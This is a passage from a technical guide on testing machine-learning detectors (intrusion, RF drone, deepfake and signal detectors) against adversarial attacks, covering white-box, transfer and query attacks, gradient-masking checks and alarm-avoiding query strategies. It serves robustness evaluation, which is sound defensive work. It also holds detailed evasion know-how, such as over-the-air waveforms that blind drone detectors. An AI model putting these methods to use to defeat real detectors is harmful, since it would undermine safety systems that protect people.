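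If the detector randomizes its input, the attack needs new random draws at every step. Athalye and colleagues describe an image classifier that randomly resizes and pads each picture. When its developers attacked a small, fixed set of these patterns, accuracy was still 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues drew from the full range and cut accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

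For the same reason, the final test should use delays and channels that were not used in the attack. Counting an attack as successful only if it works ten times out of ten is too strict for measuring a detector's worst case. If a signal escapes detection in 70 of 100 new draws of delay and channel, an attacker who transmits it once has a 70% chance of success, so the tester should count it as 0.7 of a miss.

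#### Alarms that need several frames

Some detectors score short frames and raise an alarm only if enough of the scores exceed a threshold. Suppose the rule is three frames out of five, the threshold is 0.5, and the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.3. Four frames exceed the threshold, but the attacker can prevent the alarm by lowering only the 0.6 and the 0.55 to below 0.5.

An attack that minimizes the average score could use its perturbation budget on the wrong frames. Lowering both 0.9 scores to 0.6 reduces the average from 0.65 to 0.53, but four frames still exceed the threshold. Lowering the 0.6 and 0.55 scores to 0.5 reduces the average only to 0.62, but it prevents the alarm because only two frames still exceed the threshold.

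A better loss sets aside the two highest frames and adds up how far the others exceed the threshold. Here the loss is 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and it reaches zero exactly when the alarm stops. For a rule of k frames out of n, the loss sets aside the k − 1 highest frames in each group of n. If the groups overlap, the tester adds up the losses for all the groups.

#### Tree ensembles

Detectors that score features, such as many intrusion detectors, often use an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the average packet exceeds 500 bytes, and adds a fixed amount to the score depending on the results. The score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero everywhere else.

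An exact attack searches a finite number of combinations of tree outputs. Suppose one tree adds 0.6 to the score for packets averaging over 500 bytes and 0.1 otherwise, and another adds 0.5 for connections over 10 seconds and 0.2 otherwise. The four possible scores are 1.1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Larger ensembles have far too many combinations to list, but an integer-programming solver can search them without trying each one. It uses a yes-or-no variable for each dividing value, such as 500 bytes, picks one output per tree and rules out contradictory answers.

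If the solver proves that no permitted combination brings the score down to the threshold, no attack exists within that feature budget. When the solver is too slow, a local search can move one feature at a time just past a dividing value and keep the change that lowers the score most. An attack may exist even if the local search fails to find one. With either method, the tester has to build a real signal with the chosen features before counting a success.

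### AutoAttack and the two-class problem

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard suite for image classifiers, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. A classifier counts as robust on an input only if all four fail.

| Part | How it searches | Change for a two-class signal detector |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Fixed budget, 100 steps | Use the raw score if the probability is close to 1 |
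| Auto-PGD with difference-of-logits ratio | Fixed budget, 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | Replace the loss; there is only one wrong class |
| FAB (fast adaptive boundary) | Minimum-norm, 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | Use the harmless class as the only target |
| Square Attack | Random changes guided by scores, with no gradients, up to 5,000 queries | Change stretches of the signal instead of square image patches |

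AutoAttack was tested on 49 image models without random steps. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend the suite as a minimum test for new defences.

The second part doesn't work on a two-class detector, for a mathematical reason. Logits are the raw numbers that a model gives to each class before converting them into probabilities. If z_y is the logit of the correct class, the original paper defines the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) as

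DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Because of the denominator, multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect on the loss. A model therefore can't defeat the attack simply by producing very large logits. But a two-class detector has no third logit, so the loss is undefined. The version that AutoAttack aims at particular wrong classes also uses the fourth-largest logit and needs at least four classes.

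Putting the second-largest logit in the denominator doesn't help. For a correctly flagged signal, the numerator and denominator would be the same, so the loss would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero. With two classes, the decision depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing that difference by its own size leaves only its sign.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on two-class ballot classifiers, keeps the numerator of the loss and drops the denominator. The shortened loss behaved as expected in its experiments. To use it, the attacker lowers the difference between the harmful and harmless logits if the detector has two logits, or the raw score if it has one output. Dropping the denominator has little effect on the attack, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign or direction. The scale of the logits matters only if they are too extreme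 for the computer's arithmetic.

### Choosing attacks and dividing the computation

Two attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, a benchmark of 102 attacks on nine image networks. Each attack had the same limit on computation, measured in forward and backward passes through the model.

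AttackBench compares each attack with the best result that any attack achieved on each input. Its optimality score is based on how far an attack lowers the curve of robustness against perturbation size. If all the attacks together remove 10 units of area under the curve and one attack alone removes 9, that attack scores 90%. On a set of small images, one software library's implementation of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and another's scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester should therefore try an attack implementation on a model with known results before using it on a detector.

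Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ask how to divide a limited amount of computation among several attacks. They use "attack frontier" to mean the best result from the whole pool. Their method starts with nothing allocated and repeatedly adds passes to whichever attack moves the combined result furthest toward the frontier per extra pass, with a limit of 1,000 passes for a single run. It stops when it reaches the total, which they set at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per input.

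When the limit is on the change to each value, the 4,000-pass plan uses 2,400 passes for Auto-PGD with a DLR loss, 800 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 800 for another minimum-norm attack. Random restarts use almost half of the total. A two-class detector would need a different plan because it can't use the DLR loss.

The plans were chosen using 17 image defences and tested on 13 others. The table shows on how many of those 13 the 12,000-pass plan matched or beat AutoAttack.

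| Limit on the perturbation | Whole curve | Standard budget only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Energy | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Largest single change | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The differences at the standard budget were small. On average, the new method lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack under the energy limit, but by 0.2 points less under the limit on the largest change. Its main advantages are producing a whole curve and letting the tester set the cost.

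The curves matter because the ranking of defences can change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the energy budget, 17 of 20 defences on one image data set moved by at least five places in the ranking. On another data set, all ten defences moved by at least two places as the limit on the largest change varied. But under that limit, they found only one pair of defences whose curves crossed above the standard budget. Two detectors can also swap places in this way, so a comparison should cover the whole range of budgets in the threat model.

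A curve can also save computation. More attack passes can only lower the curve, so if a short attack already puts a new detector below the old one at every budget, a longer attack on the new detector can't reverse the result. The old detector should already have had the full test, because a weak attack would make it look better than it is.

Both studies concern image classifiers and gradient-based attacks. Their methods also apply to signals, but their rankings of attacks may not. Scionis and colleagues also warn that their pool can't fairly test a defence that has steps without gradients.

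### Checking that the attack works

A detector shows gradient masking when its gradients don't help an attacker find escapes that exist. Masking makes the detector look robust without making escapes rarer, and it can be accidental. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes. A rounding step or a numerical error can make the gradient missing or wrong. Random steps can make a single gradient unrepresentative. A very long chain of computation can make the gradient vanish or grow out of control.

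Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which their developers claimed were robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Gradient masking remains a problem. A literature review by Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites work from 2025 that found it in some settings of a popular training method and in defences that clean the input with a diffusion model.

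Simple checks can reveal many of these failures. They test the attack, so if one fails, the measured detection rate is probably too high.

| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the perturbation limit | Every signal escapes | A bug in the attack or unusable gradients |
| Increase the budget gradually | The detection rate falls or stays the same | The search gets stuck, or the step size doesn't suit the budget |
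| Use more steps | The detection rate falls or stays the same | The steps are too large, or the program returns the last signal instead of the best |
| Try random noise of the same size | Noise does worse than the attack | The gradients point in unhelpful directions |
| Run a black-box attack on the same signals | It does no better than the white-box attack | Masked gradients, or a poor choice of loss |

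For the first check, the tester should lift any limit on which samples the attacker can change and any rule that the signal must still do harm, because these may make some escapes impossible at any strength. If x is the harmful signal and h is any harmless signal that raises no alarm, adding the perturbation h − x to x produces h, so a budget of ‖h − x‖ is then enough to escape detection. An attack that fails with this budget has missed a solution that the tester already knows.

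Running an attack for more steps should never make the results worse, but it doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein found that with most fixed step sizes, the loss stopped improving after a few steps. If a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, that is a particularly clear warning, because the longer attack has probably become stuck.

To check the gradient attack against random noise, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random perturbations within the budget. If one succeeds on a signal where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs to be improved.

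Croce and Hein's results include a real example of the problem that the last check is meant to find. One image classifier had an accuracy of 79.3% without an attack, and its developers reported 52.4% under attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 40.0% and FAB had no effect, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. The developers had designed the classifier's activation function to jump abruptly as the input changes in order to spoil the gradients. The comparison is valid only if both attacks use the same signals and the same budget. In one intrusion-detector study, a query attack appeared stronger than the white-box attack, but the two were tested on different samples.

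A detector can pass every check and still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues present these signs as typical of masking but don't claim the list is complete.

### Why each detector needs its own attack

The next step is an adaptive attack on the finished detector. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that all thirteen of the defences it examined were much weaker than claimed. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

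The tester starts with plain PGD on the whole detector and changes the attack only if it fails. In that case, the tester looks for the component responsible, adjusts the loss or the gradient to deal with it, and tries again.

The loss that an attack minimises should fall only when the attack gets closer to success. Suppose a system raises an alarm if either its main score or its tampering score exceeds 0.5. One altered signal scores 0.1 and 0.7, and another scores 0.45 and 0.45. The first has the lower total, 0.8 against 0.9, but only the second avoids an alarm. An attack that minimises the total could therefore produce a signal that raises an alarm. Minimising the higher of the two scores prevents this.

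Another approach works well against defences that look for signs of tampering. The tester picks a harmless signal and alters the harmful one until the two produce similar values in an inner layer of the network. The later layers and any check that reads the inner layer then receive nearly the same input as they would from the harmless signal.

Researchers disagree about how far adaptive attacks can be automated. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that they can't be, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches through many combinations, including loss functions from earlier adaptive attacks. Such a search can save a tester time, but it covers only the options its designers included. Those probably don't include a signal detector's frame rule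 or radio channel, which someone would have to add by hand.

Any later change to the detector requires a new adaptive attack. If the developers add a noise filter after a poor result, rerunning the old attack shows only whether the filter stops an attack that was not designed to evade it.

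## Transfer attacks: testing with substitute models

A transfer test measures how well a detector withstands an attacker who lacks its parameters and must develop attacks on substitute models, called surrogates. The result depends heavily on which surrogates the tester chooses.

### Why attacks carry over

Two detectors that learn the same task from similar data often rely on the same features of a signal, so a change that lowers one score tends to lower the other. Simple linear detectors show how large the effect is. Suppose the target's score has weights w, the surrogate's has weights v, and θ is the angle between them. The best attack on the surrogate moves the signal a distance ε straight against v. This lowers the target's score by

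ε‖w‖ cos θ,

while a white-box attack of the same size would lower it by ε‖w‖. In a signal of 10,000 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with w. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 is a poor copy of the target, but its attack is still 20 times as effective as noise of the same size. To match a white-box attack, it needs five times the amplitude, or 14 dB more power.

A neural network's gradient changes as the attack alters the signal, so a long attack can end at a local minimum that exists only in the surrogate. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) cites research in which smoother surrogates and better-aligned gradients both improved transfer.

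Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured which similarities between detectors help attacks transfer. They trained 60 detectors by combining six backbones (the main network that extracts features), two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data, and tried attacks from each detector on all the others. They compared pairs that shared one property with pairs that didn't, while holding the other relevant properties fixed. Under AutoAttack, a shared backbone raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. Under CW-EOT, an attack that pushes the score well past the threshold and averages over small shifts, rotations and noise, shared pretraining and shared training data raised it most, by 21 and 19 points.

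### Running the test

1. Train or obtain several surrogates, and check that each catches most harmful signals when there is no attack.
2. Train them on data that the target has never seen, from different recording sessions and, if possible, different devices and sites.
3. Attack the surrogates jointly, within the threat model's perturbation budget and physical limits.
4. Tune the attack on a spare surrogate that stands in for the target.
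5. Save the attacked signals in the format that the target reads, and change nothing afterwards.
6. Run the target once on the original signals, on the same signals with random noise of equal power, and on the attacked signals.

The first step matters because a surrogate that already misses the signal is of little use for developing an attack. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built *RAID*, a benchmark of 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They found that one published detector classified only 2% of their images correctly, and that retraining raised this to 99%.

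A joint attack needs the surrogates' scores on a common scale. Mamede and colleagues measure each score from the detector's own threshold:

m(x) = logit p(x) − logit τ,

where p is the probability that the signal is harmful, τ is the threshold and logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). The detector raises an alarm when m is zero or more. For M surrogates, the attack can then minimise

(1/M) Σ max(mᵢ(x + δ) + κ, 0),

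where κ is a safety margin. If κ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the attack works on a surrogate until its probability falls to 0.27 and then concentrates on the others. The margin helps because a signal that barely escapes the surrogate may still set off the target.

Extra steps can weaken a transfer attack by fitting it too closely to the surrogates. Eddoubi and colleagues stop after ten steps for this reason. In their tests, using 30 steps instead of ten changed the success rate by at most 4.6 percentage points.

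Testers can easily make the mistake of tuning a transfer attack on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) allows no queries to the target while the attack is being computed. *ARMOR++* (2026) also forbids using the target to choose settings or select among finished candidates. If a tester tries ten versions of an attack on the target and reports the best, the target's responses have guided the attack, so the result belongs with query attacks.

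For the RAID benchmark, Eddoubi and colleagues chose their step size by its average success against the same seven detectors that later served as held-out targets. At the smallest budget, changing the step size raised success from 40.1% to 64.8%. An attacker who couldn't see those detectors' responses might have chosen a worse step size.

### A ladder of surrogate knowledge

A single transfer result doesn't show how much the attacker had to know. Testers can vary the surrogates across three levels, always training them on data separate from the target's.

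| Level | Surrogates | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | One, with the target's architecture | Exactly which architecture the target uses |
| All architectures | Several, including one with the target's architecture | A list of candidates that includes the right one |
| Held-out architecture | Several, none with the target's architecture | The task and the type of signal |

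*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) has a finer scheme of eight cases, based on whether the attacker matches the target's data source, architecture and class balance. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied four of these cases to five deepfake detectors. A short projected gradient descent attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with the target's architecture and data, 89.8% with a different architecture but the same data, and about 66% in the two cases with different data. The 66% figure is hard to interpret because it includes images that the detectors would have misclassified without an attack, and the detectors made more of these errors on the second data set.

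Training the substitute model on the target's own data makes an outside attacker look stronger than they are. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that access to the target's training data inflates transfer rates. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) asks when an attacker would realistically know nothing about a model yet have its exact training set. This could happen if the developers trained the model on a public data set, in which case the threat model should include that fact.

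Random splitting is a weak way to separate the surrogate's data from the target's, because neighbouring stretches of one recording can end up in both sets. In one test on radio transmitter recognition, Ma and colleagues separated the data more thoroughly by recording the surrogate's from ten devices and the target's from ten others about four months later. The attack still caused errors on 81.7% of packets when the target was a convolutional network and the surrogate was a smaller one.

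### A drone detector under transfer attack

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* reports results for all three levels on a signal detector. The researchers recorded four types of drone (Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600) in the 2.4 GHz band and converted the recordings to spectrograms. They trained five object-detection networks to find and label each drone's signal. They trained the targets on 40% of the data and the surrogates on a separate 40%, and kept the remaining 20% for testing. All the training recordings came from the same drones in the same shielded room, so the two training sets were very similar.

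The attack is a waveform about half a millisecond long, which a separate transmitter repeats in a loop. It has a tenth of the drone signal's power (10 dB less). The researchers computed it with random time shifts, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronise it with the drone. The attack lowers the detector's confidence in one type of drone while changing its response to the others as little as possible.

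The table gives the average precision for the Mavic 2 Zoom when the researchers added the waveform digitally. Average precision combines the share of signals found with the share of detections that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Condition | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
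| Random noise | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| White-box | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Same architecture | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| All architectures | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Held-out architecture | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Random noise had almost no effect, so the added power alone can't explain the losses. Attacking all five surrogates together worked better on every target than attacking only the one with the target's architecture. The three levels differ in the number of surrogates as well as in the attacker's knowledge. Attacking the four non-matching surrogates together worked about as well on average as attacking the matching one alone.

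Leaving the target's architecture out of the surrogates made the most difference for Faster R-CNN, whose average precision rose from 0.23 to 0.53. When the target is a YOLO network, the surrogates still include three other versions of YOLO, but they include nothing similar to Faster R-CNN. The held-out test is therefore milder for a YOLO network than the term "held-out" implies.

Results for the other three drones varied widely. When the surrogates included all architectures, average precision ranged from 0.03 for the Matrice 600 on YOLOv11 to 0.92 for the Mavic Pro on Faster R-CNN. Without an attack, the three drones averaged at least 0.96 on every detector, so the Mavic Pro attack barely worked on Faster R-CNN.

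The researchers then transmitted the all-architectures waveform for the Mavic 2 Zoom over the air. Each cell shows the share of the drone's signals that the detector missed, first without the attack and then with it.

| Distance | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.7% → 100% | 1.0% → 100% | 0.7% → 71.5% | 0.4% → 100% | 3.9% → 90.3% |
| 5 m | 0.9% → 100% | 0.2% → 100% | 5.2% → 100% | 1.7% → 100% | 2.9% → 90.7% |
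| 7 m | 3.0% → 100% | 1.3% → 99.5% | 9.6% → 100% | 3.0% → 100% | 7.6% → 87.5% |

The detectors missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals during the attack, so it didn't simply blind them.

The two tables use different measures, which may be why the attack looks stronger over the air than in the digital test. The over-the-air test used a fixed confidence threshold of 0.4. An attack that pushes every correct detection just below 0.4 causes 100% misses, but average precision could stay well above zero because it also counts detections at lower thresholds. The study doesn't report a false-positive rate at the 0.4 threshold.

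The researchers adjusted the transmitter's power to reproduce the signal levels of the digital test, so the results at the three distances don't show the attack's range. They tested in an office, at fixed distances, with drones that were switched on but idle, whereas a flying drone's signal changes in strength and frequency as it moves. They also didn't report results for a random-noise transmission or for the held-out level over the air, both of which would be useful in a fuller test.

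### Reading a surrogate-by-target matrix

A transfer matrix has one row for each surrogate and one column for each target. The one below uses five of RAID's seven detectors. Two use CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, two use the convolutional network ResNet-50, and one analyzes small patches of the image. Each cell shows the drop in AUROC caused by the attack, as a percentage of the original value. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random AI-generated image a higher score than a random real one.

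| Surrogate | CLIP A | CLIP B | ResNet A | ResNet B | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP A | 100 | 92 | 4 | 6 | 29 |
| CLIP B | 78 | 94 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| ResNet A | 10 | 41 | 100 | 99 | 59 |
| ResNet B | 7 | 35 | 93 | 100 | 57 |
| Patches | 4 | 19 | 8 | 4 | 100 |
| All of RAID's seven except the target | 87 | 94 | 87 | 74 | 55 |

The diagonal holds the white-box results, which are all high here. A low value would mean that the attack failed even on the model it was computed for, so the rest of that row would be weak evidence about the targets.

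A tester assessing one detector should read down its column. Attacks made with either ResNet or the patch detector reduce CLIP A's AUROC by 10% or less, but attacks made with CLIP B reduce it by 78%. The average reduction across these four surrogates is 25%, which hides the weakness. A tester whose only surrogate was a ResNet would have missed it.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Attacks built on ResNet A reduce the patch detector's AUROC by 59%, but attacks built on the patch detector reduce ResNet A's by only 8%. Xing and colleagues found a smaller difference in simulated radar data, where their attack succeeded 53% of the time from convolutional networks to Transformers and 67% in reverse. A tester therefore can't infer a missing result from the result in the opposite direction.

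The last row shows the joint attack, which is strong against every target without any knowledge of the target's model family. But against the ResNets and the patch detector, the best single-surrogate attack did more damage, so a tester should run the joint attack and each single-surrogate attack.

The reported success rate depends on how results are combined across surrogates and attacks. In the study by Mamede and colleagues, the average success rate across surrogates was 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for CW-EOT. The rate was 64% when they counted an image as a success if any permitted surrogate and attack produced a version that fooled the target, even though they had excluded surrogates with the target's backbone or full training data. But each target received 60 or 80 versions of every image, so the 64% rate applies to an attacker who can try them all or knows which will work. For an attacker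 with one attempt, who has to choose a version in advance, the result for a single preselected attack is more relevant.

### Choosing the surrogates

Architecture family doesn't always predict transfer as well as it did in RAID. When Ma and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, attacks made with a smaller convolutional network succeeded 52.3% of the time, the lowest rate of the five substitutes they tried. Attacks made with a small recurrent network, which processes the signal in sequence, succeeded 86.8% of the time.

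A substitute model's pretraining can matter as much as its architecture. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) describes attacks on detectors of AI-generated singing. An attack developed on two sizes of the same speech network succeeded only 57% of the time against a different family of networks. The best pair of substitutes combined networks with different pretraining tasks, and adding a third brought little improvement. But one pair of very different networks did badly because their gradients conflicted.

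The surrogate set should therefore include at least one model that shares the target's architecture, one that shares its pretraining, and one from a distant family. If the tester knows that the airfield's drone detector runs YOLO on spectrograms, the set could include the same YOLO version trained on recordings from another site, another network built on the target's pretrained weights, Faster R-CNN, and a network that reads the waveform directly. The tester needs one more network for tuning.

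If the target is a sealed product, the tester may not know which models it resembles. The best option is then to include one surrogate from each plausible family and any public pretrained network the vendor could have used. The report should state that the set may contain no model similar to the target.

### When accuracy falls to 50%

Some detectors of AI-generated images pass a picture through a generative model and measure how closely the model reproduces it. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, tested three such methods, each with images from four generators. A white-box attack cut accuracy to almost zero. When the attack was developed on a surrogate that used a different method from the target, the target's accuracy averaged between 49% and 52%. These averages cover all combinations of generators, and in most combinations the surrogate and target also had different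 generators.

Half of the test images were real and half generated, so a detector that gives every image the same label scores 50%. Jiang and colleagues report that the detector did this, but the accuracy figure doesn't show which label it chose. In a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless signals, a detector that never raises an alarm is useless because it misses all the harmful signals and lets the attacker through unnoticed. One that always raises an alarm misses none, but it is also useless because it produces 1,000 false alarms.

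The team fed the detectors random noise to see how they label unfamiliar input. AEROBLADE labeled all of it real, while DIRE labeled all of it generated when its training images came from one particular generator. If attacked images have the same effect, AEROBLADE will miss every generated image and that version of DIRE will raise a false alarm on every real one. This is another reason to test attacks on harmful and harmless signals separately.

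All three methods rely on reconstruction error, so even a surrogate that uses a different method is fairly similar to the target. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether attacks transfer to detectors that don't rely on reconstruction error.

### When an attack fails to transfer

A transfer attack may fail because the target is robust, because the surrogates are too different from the target, or because the attack is too weak. Xing and colleagues compared attacks using the same convolutional surrogates and Transformer targets. A standard attack succeeded 20% of the time, while their own succeeded 53% of the time.

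The spare surrogate can help distinguish these cases. If the frozen signals fool neither the spare nor the target, the attack probably doesn't transfer and the test is uninformative. If they fool the spare but not the target, the attack can transfer, and the target differs in some way that matters. A white-box attack on the target with the same budget then shows whether that difference makes the target robust. If the white-box attack succeeds, the target is vulnerable and the transfer attack missed the weakness.

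Eddoubi and colleagues warn that passing their benchmark doesn't prove a detector robust. They tried the images on nine detectors outside the original seven. At the middle budget, AUROC fell by 13% to 28% for the four detectors they had built themselves and by 20% to 81% for the five independent ones. Random noise reduced AUROC by 10% to 16% on average, depending on the budget, but they ran that control only on the original seven. Noise could therefore account for most of a 13% fall in a new detector, so testers have to run the control on the target itself.

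## Query attacks: setting a realistic budget of attempts

The strength of a query attack depends on how many signals the attacker can submit. A test of a safety-critical detector needs two limits, one for queries that raise an alarm and one for queries that don't.

The search also depends on what the attacker sees. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the detector's score and can tell that a change helped even while the alarm still sounds. An attacker who sees only whether the alarm sounds, as in a decision-based attack, learns nothing from a change that leaves the result the same, and so has to work close to the threshold.

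### Searching with scores

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, describe a score-based attack called SimBA, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code:

1. Choose a set of directions at right angles to one another, such as single samples or cosine waves of different frequencies.
2. Pick an unused direction at random, add a small amount ε of it to the signal, and submit the result.
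3. If the score falls, keep the change.
4. If it doesn't, subtract the same amount instead and submit again. If that doesn't help either, discard the direction.
5. Repeat until the alarm stops or the budget runs out.

Because the directions are at right angles to each other, the perturbation's size after T steps is at most ε√T. Suppose a signal has 10,000 samples and a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, and the attacker's perturbation is limited to 3% of the signal's energy. Its squared size can then reach 300. With ε = 0.5, that allows 1,200 steps, or about 1,800 queries at the 1.5 queries per step that Guo and colleagues report for images. Halving ε allows four times as many steps within the same limit, so a tester who wants small steps needs a much larger query budget.

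The number of queries also depends on the directions in which the attack changes the input. On 1,000 images, the median attack took 944 queries when it changed single pixels and 582 when it used low-frequency waves. For a radio or sound detector, the tester can choose waves within the band that the attacker's equipment can transmit.

Square Attack, the score-based part of AutoAttack, uses the full perturbation budget at every step and changes one randomly placed patch of the image at a time. The patches shrink on a fixed schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) report in *Square Attack* that, on a large set of images, the attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind.

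### Searching with alarms only

HopSkipJump is a decision-based attack by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. It starts from a version of the signal that raises no alarm and brings it closer to the original:

1. Find a version that raises no alarm. *Back in Black* (2021) describes adding random noise to the original until the decision changes.
2. Search between this version and the original for the boundary where the alarm starts, halving the interval with each query.
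3. From the boundary, try n small random changes rᵢ. Set zᵢ to +1 if the alarm stays silent and −1 if it sounds. The average of zᵢrᵢ estimates the direction that leads away from the alarm.
4. Take a large step in that direction, and halve it until the signal raises no alarm.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the perturbation is within its limit or the query budget runs out.

Take an invented detector that raises an alarm when two numbers add up to more than 10. The harmful signal is (8, 8), and the attacker has a silent version at (0, 8). The search between them finds the boundary at (2, 8), a distance of 6 from the original. The attacker then tries four changes:

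| Change | Sum after the change | Alarm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 11 | Yes | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 11 | Yes | (0, −1) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | 9.8 | No | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 9.8 | No | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The average contribution is (−0.3, −0.3), so the attacker should lower both numbers equally. The attacker steps to (0, 6), which raises no alarm, then searches towards the original again and finds the boundary at (3.2, 6.8). The distance has fallen from 6 to 4.9, and the smallest possible distance is 4.2.

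Real detectors round their inputs, which can disrupt a query attack's search. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) points out that many decision-based attacks rely on differences far smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A tester should therefore round every submitted signal to values that the sensor's analog-to-digital converter can produce.

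### Which attacks suit tree ensembles

SimBA needs a score that varies continuously. A tree ensemble's score changes only when a feature crosses one of the trees' split thresholds, so most small steps leave it unchanged and SimBA discards them. A random search with larger jumps, like Square Attack's, is more likely to cross a split threshold. HopSkipJump doesn't need a continuous score, but the tester should first put the features on a common scale. Otherwise a random change might be huge for one feature and too small to matter for another.

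Ghosh and colleagues used a decision-based attack on intrusion detectors for industrial plants. The attack shifts one sensor's readings by a fixed share of their range, shifts the readings of correlated sensors along with them, and submits a batch of consecutive readings. It then keeps the shift that changes the most decisions in the batch. This count gives the attacker a rough score even though each decision is only yes or no.

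The attack cut the share of harmful readings detected by a random forest from 98% to zero. It also cut detection to zero for two of three decision trees. The third tree had been trained on adversarial examples, and its detection rate fell from 59% to 37%. A support vector machine's detection rate rose from 85% to 100%, but only because it flagged every reading as harmful.

### Why a total query count misleads

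Most studies of query attacks count all queries equally. That makes sense when the attacker pays a fixed fee per query, but an alarm can lock an account or bring an investigator. Debenedetti and colleagues propose a different measure:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of an alarm.

The researchers ran existing decision-based attacks on an image classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the original label. The table shows the median number of queries needed to reach a set perturbation size.

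| Attack | Limit on the perturbation | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Energy | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Energy | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump | Energy | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| RayS | Largest single change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Close to half of HopSkipJump's queries raise an alarm because random changes around a nearly flat boundary land on either side about equally often. Score-based attacks raise alarms more often because they usually start from the harmful signal itself, so every query raises an alarm until one succeeds. SimBA's median of 944 queries would mean 943 alarms.

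### Attacks that avoid alarms

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to raise fewer alarms. Suppose an attacker divides the line between a silent signal and the harmful one into 10,000 steps and wants to find where the alarm starts. Repeatedly halving the interval takes few queries, but about half of them raise alarms. Moving one step at a time from the silent end raises only one alarm. A two-stage search moves 100 steps at a time until the alarm sounds, then searches the last 100 steps one by one.

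| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | About 14 | About 7 |
| Two-stage | Up to about 200 | 2 |
| One step at a time | Up to 10,000 | 1 |

The redesigned attacks cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 compared with the originals, but their effect on total queries varied widely. The new RayS cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 and made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total. The new HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by less than half and made hundreds of times as many queries in total.

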